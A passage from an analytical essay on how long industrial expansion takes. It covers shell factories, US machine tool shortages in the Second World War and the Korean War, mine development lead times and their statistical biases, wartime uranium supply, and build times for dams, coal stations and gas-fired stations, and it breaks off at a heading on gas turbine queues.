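The clearest European success is a shell factory that the arms company Rheinmetall built at Unterlüß, in northern Germany. Rheinmetall broke ground in February 2024 and opened the plant 18 months later, in August 2025. According to UNN's *Новий завод Rheinmetall вже передав Україні десятки тисяч 155-мм снарядів* (2026), the factory made tens of thousands of shells for Ukraine in under a year, and its capacity is due to reach 350,000 a year in 2027, or about 29,000 a month. The plant took about as long as Willow Run to produce its first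 output and, if Rheinmetall keeps to its plan, will take at least as long to reach its full rate. Shells are far simpler to make than Willow Run's bombers, but the Unterlüß plant was built without the urgency of a world war.

Rheinmetall's planned shell factory in Ukraine had produced nothing after more than two and a half years and faced closure (GAU, *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown*, 2026). On 10 November 2026, four years and eight months after the invasion, two companies in the German Diehl group opened a production line for 155 mm shell bodies in Röthenbach, Bavaria (hartpunkt, *Diehl Metall und Diehl Defence weihen neue Produktionslinie für Hüllen von 155-mm-Artilleriegeschossen*, 2026). The Unterlüß dates suggest that a determined company can build a shell factory in a year and a half, so much of the longer wait came from governments and companies deciding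 late to build.

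## How long did machine tool shortages last?

The United States was short of machine tools for about three years in the Second World War, from early 1940 until around the end of 1942. It ran short again soon after the Korean War began in June 1950, this time for at least two years.

Machine tools, such as lathes and drills, are power-driven machines that shape metal by cutting, pressing, hammering or shearing it. In *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952), the Senate Select Committee on Small Business counted more than 300 types, some smaller than a desk and others weighing hundreds of tons. Almost every factory needs them, or needs machines made with them. But the industry that supplied them was small, with about 300 companies that typically had 200 to 250 workers each. In a normal year, the whole industry sold about as much as one large carmaker sold in a month.

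Toolmakers need machine tools too, so they usually have to keep some of their own output to expand. In an invented example, toolmakers own 1,200 machines, which together make 100 new ones a month. To double their capacity, they keep half of what they make until they own 2,400 machines. Their customers' supply immediately drops from 100 tools a month to 50, and returns to 100 only after about 17 months, when capacity has doubled. The toolmakers can then sell all 200 tools they make each month, but another five months pass before customers have received as many in total as they would have without the expansion. These delays would be longer if new machines didn't go straight to work with trained operators.

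### From 1940 to 1942

Aircraft makers began placing large orders for machine tools in February 1940, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. Niles-Bement-Pond, one of the biggest toolmakers, then had $9 million of unfilled orders, the most in its history. By the end of the year the industry had doubled its sales and added 30% to its floor space, but it still had enough orders to keep it working at full capacity for about a year. Most toolmakers had resisted pressure to expand and wanted to ration tools among their customers instead.

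| Year | US machine tool output ($ million) | Multiple of 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 200 | 1 |
| 1940 | 400–450 | 2–2¼ |
| 1941 | 775–840 | about 4 |
| 1942 | 1,540 | 7.7 |

The 1939 figure and the lower 1940 figure come from *Defense*, an official bulletin of the Office for Emergency Management. The trade association's figures, in Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, are higher for 1940 and lower for 1941. The 1942 figure comes from the Senate report.

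Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*, the source of the higher output figure for 1941, says the industry's workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000 between 1939 and 1941. Output therefore grew faster than employment. Longer hours, subcontractors and higher prices probably explain most of the difference.

*Time* reported that from March 1941 the government asked toolmakers to stop supplying civilian customers. In May the government appealed to them to work three shifts, seven days a week (*Army may send skilled men back to work*, 1941). The War Production Board wanted $166 million of tools a month for 1942, or about $2 billion over the year, and the industry delivered about three-quarters of that.

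In December 1942 the board announced that toolmakers still had more than $1 billion of unfilled orders, enough for nine months' work, according to *Machine Tools* (1942), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Wairarapa Times-Age. Much of this backlog may have been tools already being built, so it doesn't necessarily indicate a severe shortage. By the early 1950s a machine tool took 6 to 12 months to build, so a toolmaker who started every order as soon as it arrived would have had a similar backlog. Tools were simpler in 1942 and presumably faster to build, so some orders were probably still waiting to be started.

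Other evidence suggests that the shortage eased at about this time. Aircraft officials stopped treating machine tools as their main worry around the end of 1942. Rosenblatt (2018), an advocate of government-led industrial investment, reports that federal lending to the industry fell from $1.3 billion in 1942 to $223 million in 1943. A reasonable estimate of the relief time is 34 months, from February 1940 to December 1942. If the shortage lasted until toolmakers had filled every order on their books that December, it ended around September 1943, after 43 months. Some types stayed in demand longer. Warner & Swasey, which made turret lathes, did not reach peak output until mid-1943.

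Total machine tool output peaked in 1942, two years before aircraft output, partly because tools have to be made before the weapons they produce. In 1942 Time estimated that most weapons then in use were six months old and came from plants that had opened in 1941, with tools ordered in late 1940. On that schedule, a tool made in 1942 would help make weapons used in combat in late 1943 or 1944.

Tools also last a long time, so orders collapse once the new factories are equipped. For example, a factory with 100 lathes that each last 20 years normally replaces five a year. To raise its output by 10% in a single year, it must buy fifteen, but the next year it needs only five or six. Toolmakers knew this pattern well, which helps explain why they were slow to expand.

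### Did output grow eightfold, fifteenfold or fiftyfold?

Accounts of the wartime expansion give very different figures for its size, mostly because they start from different years.

| Growth | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 4 times | deliveries in 1941 and in 1939 |
| 6 times | the monthly rate by Pearl Harbor and the 1939 average |
| 8 times | output in 1942 and in 1939, in dollars |
| 9 times | the number of tools made in 1942 and in 1938 |
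| 10 times | output in 1942 and in a normal year, taken as $150 million |
| 15 times | output in 1942 and in a normal year, taken as $100 million |
| 55 times | the number of tools made in 1942 and in 1932 |

The War Production Board said in December 1942 that machine tool output was fifteen times greater than in 1939, but its own backlog figures contradict this. Filling $1 billion of orders in nine months means making about $111 million of tools a month, less than seven times the 1939 monthly average. The board, or the reporter who cabled the story, may have confused 1939 with a "normal year", when output, according to Time, was $100 million to $150 million.

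Some accounts report a fiftyfold rise, probably because they start from the bottom of the Depression. American toolmakers built only about 5,500 machines in 1932 and roughly 300,000 ten years later. The best figure for the emergency itself is an eightfold rise in three years, though some of that was inflation.

### Why did the shortage return in 1950?

After the war the government sold off 300,000 surplus tools, more than a third of the roughly 800,000 made in wartime, according to American Machinist's *1940s*. Buyers paid 15 to 20 cents on the dollar, and schools often paid less than five. Few firms needed new tools for years afterwards. By July 1950 the industry was shipping only about $25 million of tools a month, which was a fifth of its 1942 rate even before adjusting for higher prices.

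Many of the surplus tools were also the wrong kind, because jet engines had replaced piston engines and the machines of 1940 could not make the new engines. The tools that could were harder to build. A vertical turret lathe from the Bullard Company had just over 300 parts during the war and about 850 in 1952.

British and French orders and American rearmament had kept toolmakers expanding for two years before Pearl Harbor. The industry had no such head start in the Korean War, when the orders arrived all at once in 1950. In the autumn of 1951, Time reported that toolmakers would need two years to fill the orders they already had, with the peak of defence orders still to come.

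The government made the shortage worse. In January 1951 it froze prices at the level of recent shipments, and because a tool took up to a year to build, many of those prices had been set before the Korean War. Toolmakers had asked for help in September 1950, but they did not get a workable price ceiling, or priority in getting new tools for their own plants, until August 1951.

Monthly machine tool shipments roughly doubled in the year to July 1951, from $25 million to $48 million, then rose to $86 million by January 1952. Swan Bergstrom, the official who ran the programme, credited the government's new measures for the faster growth. The measures probably helped, but new workers were also becoming useful by then. Warner & Swasey had hired nearly 1,000 people in the second half of 1950, when it had only 600 production workers to train them, and its efficiency rating fell from 90 to 57.

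The machine tool backlog fell from 23 months' work in July 1951 to 17 months' in early 1952. Multiplying these figures by monthly shipments shows that the value of unfilled orders grew over that period, from about $1.1 billion to nearly $1.5 billion. The wait became shorter because output rose faster than unfilled orders. Deliveries did not overtake new orders until March 1952, and by May the backlog was down to between 13 and 14 months.

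The Senate Select Committee on Small Business expected the remaining bottlenecks to disappear by the end of 1952. If that forecast was right, the shortage took about two and a half years to relieve. It would have lasted longer under the original military plans, because part of the relief came from lower demand. The Air Force first planned for 2,400 aircraft engines a month. Officials cut this in stages to 800 and moved the peak from 1953 to 1955, at first largely because industry could not get the tools, and later to save money.

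### What did an average wait conceal?

The average backlog was a poor guide to the wait for a particular tool. In March 1952 Bullard expected to finish its existing orders for some sizes of lathe by December, and for others not until December 1953. The aircraft engine maker Pratt & Whitney faced waits of one to three years.

Toolmakers also postponed promised deliveries. O-T-M, a Texas company that made piping supplies, ordered a turret lathe in September 1950 for delivery in May 1951. The toolmaker postponed delivery five times, most recently to June 1952, which extended the expected wait from eight months to 21.

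Missing even a small share of its machine tools could delay a whole factory. Westinghouse needed 3,800 machine tools to produce a new jet engine in Kansas City. By March 1952 it had 2,000, but it could not start without 400 of the remaining 1,800, so delivering the other 1,400 sooner would not have brought first output forward. Pratt & Whitney had enough tools to keep producing, but took 15 months instead of 9 to double its output, partly because of tool shortages.

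### What shortened the wait?

The government could help most by removing toolmakers' fear of being left with unsold machines. It did this through "pool orders", in which it committed to buy tools before it knew which factories would use them. Toolmakers could then hire workers and order materials without waiting for each customer to sign. According to Rosenblatt, pool orders in the Second World War came with a 30% cash advance. In the Korean War, they totalled more than $1 billion.

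Subcontracting also helped. By early 1952 toolmakers had passed work to about 1,200 other companies, most with 5 to 50 workers. These companies accounted for more than 20% of output, a higher share than in 1942. But few outside firms could do the most precise work, which limited how much work toolmakers could subcontract.

Extra shifts were the quickest way to get more output from existing machines, but the shortage of skilled workers that slowed recruitment also limited the number of shifts. Both wartime programmes tried to keep toolmakers' employees out of the armed forces.

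Single-purpose tools could reduce the number of machines a factory needed, but they took a long time to get. Rosenblatt cites one that drilled and finished a set of holes in an aircraft engine's crankcase in 23 minutes. The job had taken 2 hours 12 minutes, so one such machine could do the work of nearly six. But in 1951 such machines took months to design and months more to build, and Pratt & Whitney waited more than two years for most of them.

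Stocks of existing machine tools gave faster relief. About half of the government-owned machines that Pratt & Whitney received after the Korean War began came from military reserves. Searches elsewhere yielded much less. Officials inspected about 26,000 machines in Japan and found some 150 acceptable American ones. By May 1952, a programme to recover surplus tools from American schools had supplied 397 machines to the armed forces and their contractors. The Air Force alone needed about 40,000 for 1952 and 1953.

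Priority lists set the order in which factories received machine tools, but could not speed up tool production. A good list would still have raised weapons output by letting some factories complete their sets of tools while others waited. The armed services did not agree on one until January 1952, and even then they took turns choosing most of the items. Buick, which had a low priority for its tank and jet engine work, kept losing its place to other contractors.

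Bringing in a new manufacturer could be quick once the parties had agreed on terms. In January 1951 the Air Force began negotiations for Fisher Body, a division of General Motors, to build Bullard's lathes. Fisher got a contract for 757 machines in September, after eight months of negotiations. Five months later, in February 1952, it was within weeks of delivering its first lathe, at about $90,000, compared with $38,000 for one from Bullard's own plant. The government then cancelled the contract because its needs had changed.

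In later decades, standard designs greatly reduced the wait for some tools. By the early 1980s, Japanese firms could deliver a grinding machine to an American customer within weeks, while an American-made one could take a year. American toolmakers had relied on long order books to carry them through slumps, and many lost their customers to imports. ITIF's *Mapping Industrial Strength* (2025) finds that the United States now lags in making and using machine tools, especially compared with other high-wage economies. In another emergency, the country would have to buy many of its tools from foreign companies, and the American government could not simply order those companies to serve its factories first.

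## How long does it take to open a mine?

A new mine takes far longer to open than a new factory. On average, production starts about 16 years after the ore is discovered, and construction takes only two or three of those years. In an emergency, the more important figure is the time needed to open a deposit that geologists have already found and engineers have studied, which is about four years in peacetime.

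The first stage is exploration, in which geologists drill to find the ore and measure how much there is. Feasibility studies then work out how to extract the metal and whether the mine would make money. If so, the owner seeks the remaining permits and raises the money to build it. Construction covers the pit or shaft, the plant that separates the metal from the rock, and often a road and a power line. The last stage is ramp-up, when production rises to its planned level.

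Paul Manalo, an analyst at the data company S&P Global, publishes a regular study of these lead times. Manalo (2023) covered 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023. Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024), in *Mine development times*, give the average number of years for each stage:

| Metal (number of mines) | Discovery, exploration and studies | End of studies to start of construction | Construction to start of production | Total |
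|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (70) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| Zinc (9) | 11.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| All mines (127) | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

The early stages are long partly because projects sit idle. A deposit may pass through several owners and several swings in the metal price before anyone builds a mine. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years to open. Twelve of those years came after its feasibility studies, as the project changed hands and its owners struggled to raise money.

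The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2021), found a similar pattern for 35 major mines that opened in the 2010s. On average, exploration and studies took 12.5 years, construction planning took 1.8 and construction took 2.6. These averages leave out some or all of the ramp-up. Manalo describes the end point as "commercial production" in one place and "production startup" in another, which can be months apart.

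Lithium projects can be quicker. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, estimates that brine projects take six to ten years and says hard-rock mines are faster. Brine sites concentrate lithium by letting the sun evaporate water from large ponds, which takes hundreds of days. Adding workers doesn't speed up evaporation, so this step is part of the serial floor unless the operator uses a newer method that extracts lithium directly from the brine.

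### Why do American mines take 13 years in one study and 29 in another?

Only three of the 127 mines were American, and they took 13 years on average, compared with 15 in Australia and 16 in Canada. When Bonakdarpour and colleagues added ten American projects that had not yet opened, the average rose to almost 29 years, the second longest in the world after Zambia's 34. The ten unopened projects must therefore average about 34 years.

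Some of those years were projected, because Bonakdarpour and colleagues assumed that projects with no expected opening date would open in 2030, which they called optimistic. Pebble, an Alaskan copper deposit found in 1990, is therefore counted as taking 40 years to open, though it may never do so. The same method gives 27 years for Canada and 20 for Australia. Mining Weekly's *US mine development timeline second-longest in world, S&P Global says* reports that Ghana, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Laos had some of the shortest times, at roughly 10 to 15 years. It also reports that an American mining lobby group paid for part of the study, although S&P Global said the group supplied no data.

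The July 2026 edition of Manalo's study also mixes operating and unopened mines. Its 16-year average for 232 mines combines an average of 14 years for the 203 operating mines with an average of nearly 30 years for the 29 unopened ones.

Unopened mines look slow partly because slow projects stay on the list longer. Suppose miners find two deposits every year, and one takes 10 years to open and the other 30. At any moment, 10 fast projects and 30 slow ones are under way. Their average lead time is 25 years, although the average for each year's discoveries is only 20. The figure for operating mines is too low, because it leaves out unfinished projects. The typical deposit that becomes a mine therefore probably takes between 14 and 30 years to open.

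### Did lead times triple?

*From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) reported that mines opened between 2020 and 2024 had a lead time of 17.8 years, nearly three times that of mines opened in the 1990s. The 2026 edition puts the lead time of unopened mines at five times the 1990s level.

The 2026 sample can't be used to compare lead times with those of the 1990s. Its operating mines were all discovered and opened between 1990 and 2025, so one that opened in 1999 can have a lead time of at most about nine years. Mines that opened in the 1990s after a longer wait are missing because they were discovered before 1990.

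An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Miners have always found five deposits a year, which take 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 years to open. The true average is 15 years, but an analyst counts only deposits found since 1990.

| Mines opened in | Lead times that can appear in the sample (years) | Average in the sample | Average in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–99 | 5 | 5 | about 6 |
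| 2005–09 | 5, 10, 15 | 10 | 10.6 |
| 2020–24 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 15 | 17.8 |

Lead times in the sample triple, although no mine has become slower to open. The example uses round numbers, so its close match with the published figures is partly luck.

The 2025 edition gives no cut-off date for discoveries, but its sample probably contains few from before 1990. Two of the slowest projects it names, Wafi-Golpu in Papua New Guinea and Donlin in Alaska, were discovered in 1990, which is consistent with a cut-off at that year. The cut-off may not be strict, because the edition also mentions three Russian mines found in "the late 1980s to early 1990s".

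The averages also change from one edition to the next. Manalo (2024) gave 12.7 years for mines opened between 2005 and 2009, but the edition a year later gave 10.6 years for the same period. The lead times of those mines were already fixed, so the sample must have changed. The 2024 edition included at least one mine discovered as early as 1986.

A fairer test groups deposits by the decade of their discovery, then compares how many had become mines after the same number of years. MinEx Consulting's *Time delay between discovery and development* (2017) did this for 4,676 deposits found since 1950. Recent discoveries were becoming mines less often and more slowly, with an average delay of around 20 years, compared with 12.4 years for all the deposits that had become mines. MinEx Consulting's *The fingerprint of a successful discovery* (2025) puts the delay at 15 to 20 years, depending on the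 metal and the place. Lead times have therefore probably grown by roughly 20–60%.

### Do permits or prices hold mines up?

Manalo blames permits for most of the delays to mines due to open from 2026 onwards. The Resolution copper project in Arizona, whose deposit was found in 1995, was supposed to start production by 2030. Native American tribes regard the site as sacred, and federal agencies have paused and withdrawn permits. In March 2026 a court allowed the owners to acquire the land and the project cleared its main federal review, but production could still slip to the mid-2030s. State permits are outstanding, and construction will be slow because the ore lies a kilometre underground.

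*Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) examined 27 approved mines in British Columbia that were due to open by 2022. Seven opened on time, seven opened late and 13 had never operated. Regulation was a publicly stated cause in only three of the 20 delays. The most common causes were economic, such as a fall in the price of the metal. The owner of the Ruby Creek molybdenum mine, for instance, stopped building it during the 2008 financial crisis.

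These findings are compatible because the Canadian study starts after a mine has passed its environmental assessment, so it leaves out the time the assessment takes and the projects that the government rejected. According to MinEx Consulting's 2025 presentation, 52% of 250 copper and gold projects that had reached the later studies had stalled, half because they would be unprofitable and half for environmental, social or governance reasons.

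*From exploration to production* (Buarque, Frenzel and colleagues, 2024) tracked 397 lithium projects from 2004 to 2022 and found that the lithium price also played an essential role in whether they advanced. The time a project had already taken was not always a useful predictor, so a project in its tenth year is not necessarily closer to opening than one in its fifth.

A government that wants mines to open sooner can act on both causes by guaranteeing a price and speeding up approvals. According to Manalo, permitting takes seven to ten years in the United States and about two in Canada and Australia. But a mine can still take years to open after a quick permit. Michigan granted the Eagle nickel and copper mine a permit in 2007, just over a year after its feasibility studies, and the mine opened in 2014.

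### How fast can a known deposit open?

The 127 mines took 3.8 years on average to reach production after their studies were complete. Permits, finance and the decision to build took about 1.5 of those years. If a government removed most of that wait, a typical mine could start production in about two and a half years, and a nickel mine in about four.

Few deposits are that far along. S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) lists 263 major copper deposits found since 1990, of which 165 are not yet in production. Only 17 of those have reached construction or preparations for production, and 135 have not completed their feasibility studies, which leaves about 13 with finished studies and no construction. If demand rose suddenly, around 30 large copper deposits would therefore be within a few years of production, and the other 135 would need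 more drilling and engineering first.

Mines on small, rich deposits have opened much faster. In May 1930 the prospector Gilbert LaBine found uranium ore at Great Bear Lake, in the far north of Canada. His company, Eldorado, wanted the ore for its radium, which sold for about $60,000 a gram. *Canada's First Uranium Mine*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, says production began in 1932. A plaque at the site, reproduced in the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Use of Canadian Uranium*, gives the year as 1933. The mine therefore took two or three years from discovery to production. However, government geologists had noted uranium in the area in 1900, more than 30 years before production began.

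### Where did the wartime uranium come from?

The Eldorado mine closed in the summer of 1940 and filled with water. In early March 1942 the American atomic bomb project ordered 60 tons of uranium oxide from the Eldorado company, and from May the project received 15 tons a month. The first shipments came from stock. The historian Robert Bothwell writes, in excerpts published by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, that Eldorado cleaned up piles of oxide in its refinery yard, began emptying its silos and sent for ore concentrate stored in Alberta. More ore was still on the docks, where the company had abandoned it in June 1940.

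Reopening the mine was slower. Supplies were reaching the site by July 1942, but the lake kept flooding the tunnels, and by 1943 problems underground were affecting deliveries.

The other main source was Shinkolobwe, in the Belgian Congo. It had also closed in 1940, and although US Army engineers went to drain it, it did not reopen until 1944. Stocks again filled the gap. The mine's owner had about 1,200 tons of rich ore in a warehouse on Staten Island. The BBC's *The forgotten mine that built the atomic bomb* (2021) says another 3,000 tonnes lay above ground at the mine, while Bothwell says about 900 tons were elsewhere in the supply chain. The two figures may cover different grades of ore.

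Shinkolobwe's ore was typically 65% uranium, while a North American mine with 0.03% was considered a good prospect. Even the waste rock contained about 20%. A US Department of Energy record of the wartime contracts lists 1,000 tons of 20% ore. The Army also obtained 200 tons of oxide from the residues of American vanadium production.

With so much ore above ground, refining became the bottleneck. Eldorado's refinery in Ontario could process 120 to 145 tons of material a month, and it could not treat Canadian and Congolese ore the same way. It processed the Congolese ore first, so Eldorado's own 350-ton contract had to wait.

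The Manhattan Project needed only a few thousand tons of uranium ore, and the radium industry had already dug up much of that as a by-product. We can't expect similar stocks to meet a sudden rise in copper demand, because the world was already mining about 21 million tonnes a year when the IEA wrote its report.

After the war, the United States and Britain needed more uranium than the old mines could supply. Canada had banned private prospecting for radioactive minerals in September 1943. Eldorado, by then a state company, began searching the Beaverlodge area of Saskatchewan intensively in 1945, but the ban on other prospectors lasted until 1948, according to CIM Magazine's *The rush for Saskatchewan's uranium*. Mines could open quickly once someone had found the ore. Gunnar, in the same area, was discovered in 1952 and began production in 1955.

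### How much can old mines, poorer ore and scrap supply?

The United States raised its copper output by about half between 1939 and 1943, mostly from existing mines. From 1942 the government paid a higher price for output above a mine's quota, which made poorer ore worth digging. A large new open pit at Morenci, Arizona, reached production in 1942, five years after its owner began removing the rock above the ore in 1937. As with the British and French aircraft orders, the decision to start came before the emergency.

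Mining companies still prefer to grow by expanding existing mines. In 2025, 43% of the world's copper exploration budget went to work around existing mines and 25% to exploration in new areas, according to S&P Global. Existing mines already have roads and power, and their geology is well understood. The Northern Miner's *PDAC* reports that copper deposits found near existing mines took 15.6 years to reach production, nearly three years less than deposits elsewhere. For gold there was no real difference. These times are measured from discovery, so they are of little use for estimating how quickly an existing pit can raise its output.

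A single expansion can be very large. In 2021 the operators of the biggest lithium mine, Greenbushes in Australia, and the biggest lithium brine site, the Salar de Atacama in Chile, planned to raise the sites' capacity more than 2.5-fold. The added output would have equalled over 70% of the world's lithium production at the time.

Lithium also shows how quickly a market can respond when deposits are easy to develop. Prices tripled between 2015 and 2017, which set off a wave of investment in Australia and elsewhere, and the new supply had brought prices back down by the late 2010s. The shortage ended within a few years, much less time than a typical copper mine takes to go from discovery to production.

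Indonesian nickel mining also grew quickly. In January 2020 the government banned exports of raw ore so that companies would process it domestically, and Chinese firms committed some $30 billion to mines and smelters in Indonesia. The country's mine output rose from roughly 0.8 million tonnes of nickel in 2020 to about 2 million in 2023. Its ore forms in weathered soil near the surface, so miners do not need deep shafts. Yet nickel mines have the longest average lead time in Manalo's 2023 study, so a metal's world average can be a poor guide to how quickly one country can raise output.

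Poorer ore is usually available at once, but using it shifts the bottleneck to trucks, crushing mills and electricity. The copper content of Chilean ore fell by 30% in about 15 years, to around 0.7%. A mine must process 43% more of this poorer ore to get the same amount of copper. Old waste can contain more metal than new ore. CIM Magazine's *Radium's first port of call in Canada* quotes two engineers who wrote in 1968 that the waste from the Great Bear Lake plant had contained more uranium than the ore of any Canadian mine opened since.

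Recycling helps less when demand is rising fast. The IEA estimates that recycling could reduce the growth in new mine supply by 25–40% by mid-century. But metal becomes scrap only when the product that contains it wears out. If products last 20 years and copper use is steady, scrap could in principle supply nearly all the copper industry needs. But if copper use doubles every five years, today's scrap comes from those products made when the economy used one-sixteenth as much copper, so even perfect recycling would cover only about 6% of demand.

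## How long does it take to build a hydro, coal or gas power station?

A large dam usually takes five years or more to produce its first electricity. A coal-fired station takes two to five years, and a gas-fired one takes one to three once work on the site begins. The gas figure currently leaves out most of the delay, because buyers of large gas turbines wait three to five years or more for delivery.

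| Station | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dnieper, Soviet Union (hydro) | construction begins, March 1927 | first power, May 1932 | 5 years 2 months |
| Hoover, US (hydro) | contract, March 1931 | first power, October 1936 | 5 years 7 months |
| Grand Coulee, US (hydro) | construction begins, July 1933 | first main generator, October 1941 | 8 years 3 months |
| Shipshaw, Canada (hydro) | construction begins, 1941 | first power, late 1942 | about 1½ years |
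| Douglas, US (hydro) | construction begins, February 1942 | first power, March 1943 | under 14 months |
| Fontana, US (hydro) | construction begins, January 1942 | first power, January 1945 | 3 years |
| Three Gorges, China (hydro) | construction begins, December 1994 | first power, July 2003 | 8 years 7 months |
| Kingston, US (coal) | construction begins, spring 1951 | first unit running, February 1954 | under 3 years |
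| Cumberland, US (coal) | construction begins, 1968 | first unit running, 1973 | about 5 years |
| Typical Chinese station, 2020s (coal) | first concrete of the main building | first unit running | about 2 years |
| Typical simple-cycle station (gas) | site work begins | station running | 1 to 1½ years |
| Typical combined-cycle station (gas) | site work begins | station running | 2 to 3 years |

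A power station can start producing power long before it reaches full output. The Dnieper station got the last of its nine generators in 1939, seven years after the first, and Grand Coulee got the last of its original eighteen in 1951. The last main turbine at Three Gorges started in July 2012, more than 17 years after construction began.

### What has to happen before a dam makes electricity?

Builders of a hydroelectric dam first have to divert the river. At Hoover Dam, on the Colorado, they dug four tunnels through the canyon walls and turned the water into them in November 1932, 20 months after signing the contract. They then sealed off the site with temporary dams and dug through the riverbed to solid rock, which took seven months. Placing the concrete took almost 24 months, and the first generator supplied power 16 months after that. Builders usually divert a river when the water is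 low, so missing that season can delay them by most of a year.

Concrete slows dam building because it gives off heat as it hardens. A very large block stays hot inside for decades, then shrinks and cracks as it cools. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge, Hoover Dam would have taken about 125 years to cool if the builders had poured it in one piece. They poured it in separate columns instead and pumped cold water through 582 miles of pipe embedded in the concrete.

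Each column also had to rise in thin layers. Builders of American dams in this period usually let each five-foot layer harden for three days. At that rate, a column as tall as Hoover Dam (726 feet) needs about 145 layers and takes more than 14 months. Extra workers can raise more columns at once but can't speed up any one column. Since the 1980s, many builders have used a drier mix with less cement. This mix gives off less heat, and bulldozers can spread it in wide sheets.

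Workers install the turbines last, although the owner has to order them years earlier. They set each turbine's steel casing in the concrete of the powerhouse, then add the moving parts. They usually install the turbines one after another, so a dam's output rises in steps.

The contractors built Hoover quickly for its size and handed it over more than two years ahead of schedule. The Soviet Union built the Dnieper station in a similar time, with American advisers and turbines. Grand Coulee needed nearly four times as much concrete as Hoover, and the government switched from a low dam to a high one after work had begun. Three Gorges was started six decades later with far better machinery, but took slightly longer than Grand Coulee to reach first power. It is a much bigger station, its builders had to keep ships moving on the Yangtze, and officials moved more than a million people out of the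 valley. Builders seem to have used better equipment more to build larger dams than to finish them sooner.

These are famous dams, so they may not be typical. The best large sample is in *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014), which covers 245 large dams built between 1934 and 2007. They took 8.6 years on average from approval to full commercial operation. Eight in ten finished late, and the average dam took 44% longer than planned. A new dam will therefore probably take longer than Hoover's five and a half years.

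### How did wartime builders finish a dam in a year?

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power agency, began building Douglas Dam in February 1942 to supply power to aluminium plants and other war industries. It closed the dam's gates a little over a year later, in time to catch the spring rains, and the first generator was running by late March 1943.

TVA built Douglas Dam quickly partly because it had just finished Cherokee Dam, a similar structure on a neighbouring river that took about 16 months to build. It reused much of the Cherokee design, moved its crews and equipment over, and worked around the clock. Douglas was also fairly small, about 200 feet high, and used roughly a sixth as much concrete as Hoover Dam. TVA had asked for Douglas in 1941, but a Tennessee senator objected to flooding good farmland, and Congress approved the money only after Pearl Harbor. Counting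 from TVA's request would add several months to the lead time.

TVA started Fontana Dam, in North Carolina, a month before Douglas and with the same wartime priority. Urgency shortened both projects, but Fontana still took three years, more than twice as long as Douglas. At 480 feet, Fontana is the taller dam, and it stands in remote mountains and contains about five times as much concrete.

Shipshaw, in Quebec, produced far more power than either. The aluminium company Alcan began building it in 1941, generated the first power in late 1942 and had all twelve generators running by the end of 1943, with a total capacity of about 900 megawatts (MW). Alcan could skip the slowest steps because it had already completed a dam a short distance upstream, at Chute-à-Caron, in 1931. It had also planned a second stage, which the Depression postponed. What remained was to dig a canal from the existing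 reservoir and build a powerhouse at the end of it. Shipshaw's year and a half to first power is therefore the time it took to extend an existing site, and shouldn't be used as the lead time for a new dam.

Grand Coulee Dam was nearly complete when the United States entered the war, but its generators were arriving slowly. The quickest gain came when the government borrowed and installed two generators built for Shasta Dam in California, where construction was running behind. This gave the aluminium plants of the Pacific Northwest power sooner.

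### Why does China build coal stations faster than the United States did?

The boiler usually determines how long a coal station takes to build. It can be as tall as a twenty-storey building, and it hangs from a steel frame so that it can expand downwards as it heats up. Crews have to finish the frame before they hang the boiler tubes, then weld thousands of joints and test them with water under pressure. Finally, they blow steam through the pipes to clear debris that would wreck the turbine. Other crews can build the turbine hall, chimney and coal yard in the meantime.

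TVA's plants again show the change over time. At Kingston, which TVA built partly to supply the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, the first unit took under three years, and all nine were running by December 1955. At Cumberland, about 15 years later, the first unit took about five years. But each Cumberland unit had a capacity of 1,300 MW, compared with 200 MW or less at Kingston. Total capacity divided by construction time was somewhat higher at Cumberland, at nearly 40 MW a month compared with about 30 at Kingston.

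Size only partly explains the longer schedules of the 1970s. New air-pollution rules led utilities to add large exhaust-cleaning equipment, and engineers were still solving problems with the first very large units. Electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. A utility with power to spare could save money by delaying a half-built station, so some stations took a long time to build because their owners were in no hurry, as with TSMC's second Arizona fab.

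Chinese builders have several advantages. They repeat a few standard designs, mostly with units of 660 or 1,000 MW. Three large manufacturers supply most of the boilers and turbines, and experienced crews move from one site to the next. Officials have also approved stations quickly. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks coal plants worldwide, reported that many projects approved in 2022 started construction within months.

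National totals suggest that a two-year construction time is realistic. By Global Energy Monitor's count, China began building about 50 gigawatts (GW) of coal stations in 2022 and 70 GW in 2023, then brought 78 GW into operation in 2025, which fits a construction time of two to three years. The comparison with TVA makes Chinese construction look slightly faster than it is, because Chinese figures usually count from the first concrete, after workers have cleared and levelled the site. This could account for a few months of the difference, but not for the three-year gap with Cumberland.

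### How long does a gas station take once the turbine is there?

A gas turbine works like a jet engine. It burns gas to spin a shaft, which drives a generator. A simple-cycle station has little equipment beyond these. The turbine arrives from the factory largely assembled, so the site crew mainly lays foundations and connects fuel, controls and power lines. A combined-cycle station also uses the hot exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine. This produces about 50% more power from the same fuel, but the boiler and steam turbine add roughly a year of work.

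A country can build a lot of gas-fired capacity in a few years when the turbines are available. In June 2015, Egypt signed contracts with Siemens for three combined-cycle stations with 24 large gas turbines. All 14.4 GW was ready by July 2018, about three years later. Siemens advertised a record time of 27.5 months, which must be counted from well after the signing.

A developer who ordered a large turbine today could clear the site, obtain permits and lay foundations while waiting for it. Most site work therefore no longer delays the plant, and faster building would shorten only the months between the turbine's delivery and when the plant first generates power.

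### How long is the queue for gas turbines?

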